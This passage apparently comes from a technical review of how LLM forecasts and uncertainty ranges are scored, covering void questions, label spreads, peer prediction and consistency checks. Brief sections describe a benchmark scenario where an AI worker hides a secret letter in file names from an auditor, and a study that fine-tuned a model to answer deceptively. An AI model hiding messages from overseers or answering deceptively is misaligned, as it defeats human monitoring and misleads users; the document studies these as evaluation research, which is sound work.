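Keeling and Street answer some of this themselves. A temperature of 1 with no words excluded reproduces the distribution the model learned, so that choice isn't arbitrary. They still see no reason to expect a belief to show up in how often the model gives each answer. The randomness of a single reply is a weaker objection, because a noisy instrument can still be informative and the researcher can average many readings.

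Another reply is that someone reading a forecast needs numbers that follow the evidence, whether or not a mental state lies behind them. Keeling and Street object that many researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, whereas a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. This is a good objection if the aim is honesty, but for forecasting, an imitation that stayed accurate on unfamiliar evidence would be enough. Yang and colleagues are similarly practical. They assume that stated uncertainty is roughly rational, while conceding that nobody can fully verify it.

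Accuracy has to be tested against information from outside the model. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods for quantifying uncertainty measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, so they miss answers that are consistent but wrong.

Hidden states might offer a more direct check on what a model reports. Keeling and Street accept that researchers can use them to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true, but point out that this doesn't show that the model holds a belief, let alone one with a degree. In the table above, the network trained to find ignorance in Gemma's hidden states scored 0.59 on questions with several right answers. Disagreeing with so weak a signal wouldn't make a stated range dishonest.

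Sampling is a more serious worry for ranges than for single numbers. If five runs of one model give probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, the ensemble method reports [0.4, 0.6]. A higher temperature would widen that range and a temperature near 0 would almost close it, even though the evidence is the same. Asking for both ends in one reply avoids this problem only if the ends are stable across replies. If they move by 0.2 from one reply to the next, a width of 0.1 means little.

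### Catching a range that is always wide

An outside test needs questions whose true probabilities are known. Datasets with many labels per item come close, such as the CIFAR-10H pictures or ChaosNLI, in which many people judge whether one sentence follows from another. But a share of 50% among fifty people has a standard error of 7 points, so such data can't confirm a narrow range for one item. (Checks of higher-order calibration also use repeated labels and have the same trouble when there are few.)

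*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking about invented worlds. Models read short memos about a paper under review, a company's finances or a possible leak, and give the probability of an outcome. The researchers wrote the rules that produce the outcomes, so they can calculate each probability exactly. They also control how many solved examples a model sees.

The models were asked for single probabilities, but one result is relevant to ranges. As the number of peer-review examples rose from 0 to 50, the average divergence from the truth fell from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, a model built for such decisions, but rose from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If Luna had stated ranges that narrowed with every example, they would have seemed well reasoned but been wrong. A tester should therefore compare the width of a model's ranges with its actual error, not just with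 the amount of evidence.

The range [0, 1] always contains the truth, so checking whether ranges contain the truth isn't enough either. Marco Zaffalon and colleagues proposed utility-discounted accuracy, a score that penalizes needless width. A forecaster who names n answers gets 1/n of a point if the right one is among them. A common version raises the credit for a pair containing the right answer from 0.5 to 0.65, since many users would prefer a cautious pair to a coin toss between the two answers.

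In an example set of yes/no questions, half have a 0.9 chance of "yes" and plenty of evidence. For the rest, the chance is 0.3 or 0.8, equally often, and nothing shows which applies to a given question. Each forecaster names one answer if every probability in her range favours it, and otherwise names both.

| Forecaster's reports | Reports that contain the true chance | Average width | Score, 0.5 for a pair | Score, 0.65 for a pair |
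|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always [0.05, 0.95] | 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| [0.85, 0.95] with evidence, [0.3, 0.8] without | 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| 0.9 with evidence, 0.55 without | 50% | 0 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

The forecaster who always gives a wide range always includes the truth, but she names both answers every time and gets the lowest score. The forecaster who widens her range only where evidence is missing does best if a correct answer given as part of a pair scores 0.65. Without that bonus, she scores slightly below the forecaster who gives exact numbers, so the ranking of those two depends on how much the user values caution.

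This score can't be used to encourage honesty, though. Suppose the second half of the questions were about coins known to land "yes" 55% of the time. An honest forecaster would answer "yes" and average 0.55 on them, while one who falsely claimed a range of [0.3, 0.8] would get 0.65. An "I don't know" button has the same weakness.

The remedy is to include questions with known odds and measure the width of the model's ranges directly. The leak memos in Dai and colleagues' benchmark would work for this. In these memos, an AI worker hides a secret letter in a file name half the time, at a position that depends on the type of report. The auditor knows only that the secret is one of m letters. If the letter at that position is one of those m letters, the chance of a leak is 26/(26 + m), which is 0.96 when m is 1, 0.87 when it is 4 and 0.76 when it is 8. A model that has been told all the rules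 should give a single number each time, however little it knows about the secret. If it has to learn the rules from examples instead, it should start with a wide range and narrow it only as its errors shrink.

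## Questions that no outcome will settle

Training gives a model no direct signal about a question that will never be settled, such as whether the First World War would have broken out if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived Sarajevo. The model's answer depends on what it carries over from questions that were settled.

### Void questions

Some questions never get a usable answer, even though the people who wrote them expected one. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, resolves a question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened. It annuls a question if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them, or if an assumption behind the question turned out to be false. Forecasters get no score in either case.

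Suppose a question has a 0.3 chance of resolving yes, a 0.1 chance of resolving no and a 0.6 chance of ending up void. If the forecaster pays a Brier penalty only when the question resolves, her expected penalty for reporting q is

0.3(1 − q)² + 0.1q² = 0.4(q − 0.75)² + 0.075.

The forecaster does best by reporting 0.75, although the chance of a yes is only 0.3. A void outcome adds nothing to her penalty, so her best report depends only on the ratio of the chance of a yes to the chance of a no, which here is 0.3 to 0.1.

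In a called-off bet, the bookmaker returns the stake if some condition fails. Bruno de Finetti used such bets to define conditional probability. A ticket that pays $1 for a yes, with a refund if the question is void, is worth 75 cents. Without the refund, it is worth 30 cents. A called-off forecast works the same way, with a penalty only if the condition holds. The 0.75 is therefore an honest estimate of the chance of a yes if the question resolves, but it misleads a reader who takes it for the chance of the event.

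| Chance of yes | Chance of no | Chance of void | Best report if only resolved questions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Any number |

The case in the third row can occur in practice. Metaculus warns about questions that have a clear way to resolve yes but none to resolve no, so the only realistic results are yes and annulment. A forecaster should then say 100%, however unlikely the event is. The question about Franz Ferdinand is in the last row.

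Calibration tests don't reveal the problem, because three quarters of the questions like the first one that do resolve will resolve yes.

### Scoring the void as an outcome

Asking for three probabilities and scoring all three outcomes fixes this. Under the three-outcome Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, the honest report of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.54, compared with 1.125 for reporting 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The reader can still recover the called-off forecast by dividing 0.3 by 0.4.

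Training can teach a model to predict that a question will be voided only if the training data includes voided questions. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used 12,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, after excluding every question with an ambiguous resolution. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model to search for evidence and forecast, with a reward of one minus the Brier score on a yes or no outcome. That reward does not give the model any credit for reporting that a question might be voided.

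Automated resolution can also miss questions that should be annulled. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write 1,499 questions and resolve them some months later. The system annulled five. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro did most of the resolving and would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question allowed that source. An expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found three that should have been annulled. The system had annulled one of them. In all three, the data needed to resolve the question were unavailable, once because of a US government shutdown.

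From that sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions were void, although only 0.3% were recorded as void. A model trained on these records with the three-outcome score would learn to assign far too little probability to void. If a resolver identifies a third of the voids and marks the rest "no", the best report for the first question in the table becomes 0.3 for yes, 0.5 for no and 0.2 for void.

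Their system also discards draft questions that seem unlikely to resolve cleanly. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a model trained on the remaining questions gets little practice at recognising ones that have no answer.

With perfect records, a model trained on many voided questions might correctly classify the question about Franz Ferdinand as one that nothing will ever settle. Training would still never have tested its probability of war given that he survived, because a conditional forecast is called off when its condition fails.

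### Forecasting the judge

A forecasting platform can avoid voiding a question by appointing someone to decide the answer. Metaculus does this for questions it considers especially important, giving the authority to a person or group it calls a Resolution Council.

When a judge settles the question, the best report is the probability that the judge will say yes. Suppose a question asks whether a company "seriously misled" its investors, and the forecaster puts the chance that the company's accounts were false at 60%. A strict judge would say yes to half of the cases with false accounts and to 5% of the others, so the forecaster should report 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. A lenient judge would say yes to every case with false accounts and to 30% of the others, so the best report would be 0.72 on the same facts and evidence.

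If everyone already knows that the accounts were false, the model only has to forecast how the judge will use the word "seriously". It can learn to predict that very well without learning anything about whether the word has a definite meaning in such a case.

A judge could give a fraction instead, ruling that a claim is half true because it holds on one of two readings. The Brier score still works with an outcome of 0.5, and the forecaster does best by reporting the average ruling she expects. But she will report 0.5 both when she is sure of a "half true" ruling and when she thinks yes and no are equally likely. To distinguish these cases, the judge needs "no determinate answer" as a separate ruling, and the forecaster has to give it a probability. Metaculus created its councils to reduce ambiguous resolutions. This gives forecasters more scores but leaves fewer records of questions that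 had no clear answer.

### Majority labels and the spread of labels

Classifiers are often trained on labels from several people who disagree. In ChaosNLI, the hundred people who judge a pair of sentences might split 62, 25 and 13 between "implies", "neither" and "contradicts". If developers keep only the majority label, as they usually do, the best report for that pair under log loss is 100% for "implies". If they train on all the labels instead, the best report is 62%, 25% and 13%.

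The target is the same whether training uses many labels per pair or one annotator's label drawn at random, because the average log loss is lowest at 62%, 25% and 13% in both cases. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares these two methods. Taking the majority vote, by contrast, removes the disagreement from the target.

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained a small language model on ChaosNLI in several ways. One was label smoothing, which moves the same share of probability from the majority label to the other options on every item.

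| Training target | Accuracy | Calibration error against the majority | Calibration error against the spread | Divergence from the spread | Correlation of model's uncertainty with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Majority label, smoothed by 30% | 77.4% | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.177 | 0.46 |
| Spread of labels | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.64 |

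Smoothing brings the probabilities closer to the spread of human labels but doesn't teach the model which sentences people disagree about. The usual calibration error ranks the methods wrongly because it compares confidence with the majority label, so a model that correctly reports a 62% split looks underconfident. About ten annotators per item gave most of the improvement in divergence, but the correlation needed 20 to 50.

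Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, got similar results with small classifiers on three datasets. Training on the spread cut the divergence by 32% for hard-to-classify pictures, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for ratings of politeness, without reducing accuracy. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but its own figures put the average nearer 20%.)

Adjusting a model's probabilities after training may provide much of this benefit. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studies ratings of cyberbullying severity, with five labels per comment. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294 against the spread of labels. Adjusting its probabilities afterwards, using only majority labels, lowered this to 0.164. Fitting the adjustment to the spread gave 0.144, and also training on the spread gave 0.137. Kohli found much less benefit from recalibration,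 but tried only one adjustable setting, which lowered the divergence from 0.226 to 0.212.

These results are good evidence that a model can learn to predict disagreement. But people may split evenly because a sentence has two meanings, or because it has one meaning that half of them missed. The score rewards the same 50% prediction in both cases. As with a judge, annotators would need a label for "no determinate answer" before a model could learn to predict that label.

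### Peer prediction

Without trusted labels, a developer can score answers against each other. Rewarding simple agreement encourages the most obvious answer. Peer prediction instead rewards an answer that helps predict another respondent's answer.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this to language models. A separate model, called the expert, assigns a probability to one participant's answer, then updates it after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the later probability minus the logarithm of the earlier one. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is about −0.69. When all participants and the expert share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can raise its expected score by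 lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then training it to prefer answers with high scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a seven-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well.

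The method is weaker where answers are less clear-cut. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.66 in science and mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and 0.33 in other subjects. The method can also reward a shared falsehood. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. A smaller expert was less susceptible to this.

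Peer prediction can reward "no determinate answer", but only if other participants give that answer to the same questions. Suppose the expert assigns a probability of 0.1 to a peer giving it, and raises that to 0.6 after seeing one participant give it. If the peer does give it, the participant earns ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.79. If the peers always choose yes or no, the same honest answer doesn't help predict theirs and earns about zero. And if every model has learned to say "experts disagree" about certain topics, those answers will predict each other whether or not experts actually disagree.

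### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) depends less on the majority. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how others will answer. Her prediction is graded with an ordinary proper scoring rule, using the poll's results as the outcome. Her own answer is scored by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so answers that are more common than people predicted score higher.

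Here is how it might grade answers to the question about Franz Ferdinand:

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| War would have come anyway | 45% | 60% | −0.29 |
| It would not | 25% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Nothing could settle this | 30% | 20% | 0.41 |

The admission scores higher than the most common answer. In theory, a person expects to score best by answering honestly, because she treats her own opinion as some evidence of what others think and so expects it to be more common than they predict. This argument applies only to a large group with shared prior beliefs. The scoring also rewards any surprisingly common opinion, including a mistake that many people made privately. Copies of one language model would be a poor group to poll because they tend to make the same mistakes.

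### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with a later forecast. Forecasters report probabilities one after another, and each sees the earlier reports. After every report, the market may end at random. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else earns according to how much her report improved on the previous one, using log loss with the final forecast in place of the outcome. If she moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and the final forecast is 0.8, she earns

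0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.167.

If the final forecast is 0.5, she loses 0.087.

Confident agreement scores better than uncertain agreement. If two forecasters both report 0.5, the log loss of one against the other is 0.693. If both report 0.99, it is 0.056. An early forecaster might therefore exaggerate to push the final one towards certainty. To counter this, several forecasters who receive flat fees report between anyone who is scored and the final report. Each brings new information, which dilutes the effect of the exaggeration. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough of these forecasters, honest reporting is strictly best as long as everyone else is honest.

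The proof assumes that forecasters share a prior and that their information is independent given the true outcome. A true outcome must therefore exist, even if nobody can observe it, as with the question of whether a policy reduced unemployment. If a question has two readings and no fact determines which is right, the market's final forecast isn't a proxy for any true outcome, but forecasters still earn money for anticipating it.

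*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, is sceptical of the simpler idea of paying traders in an ordinary market at its own closing price, and calls such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value". Researchers once settled markets on scientific replications this way, after the replications took too long, and the markets had predicted 75% of the results correctly. But those traders had expected real outcomes, so their success is weak evidence about a market in which everyone knows there will be no outcome.

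The same caution applies to training on market prices. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learn better from the prices of busy prediction markets than from outcomes, and attributes this to the noise in single outcomes. The traders in those markets also expected the questions to resolve. If a market refunds bets on void questions, its price is a called-off forecast, which gives the probability of a yes only if the question resolves. A model trained on that price will learn to report 0.75 where the overall chance of a yes is 0.3.

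### Consistency between related forecasts

A developer can also compare a model's forecasts with each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ask a model related questions and measure the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against its answers. If a model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

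−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues count as a failure. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check 58% of the time. It failed 56% of the time when they only reworded the question.

Some consistency checks predict accuracy well. One tests whether the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both P and Q. Across the models tested, failures of this check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the pattern.

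Making a model consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit, they did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on real outcomes. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several checks, including those on opposites and rewording, but fails the check on P and Q because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

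The check on opposites can penalise an honest report. The void question above has a 0.3 chance of resolving yes and a 0.1 chance of resolving no. Treated as the probabilities of an event and its opposite, these numbers allow a guaranteed profit of 0.49, a severe failure, while 0.75 and 0.25 pass. Someone whose range is [0.25, 0.75] also fails if she reports the low end for both the event and its opposite. Paleka and colleagues allow conditional questions to resolve as "None", and a developer could extend this to every question. A report of 0.3 for yes, 0.1 for no and 0.6 for "None" would then pass, but so would 0.75, 0.25 and 0, because both add up to 1.
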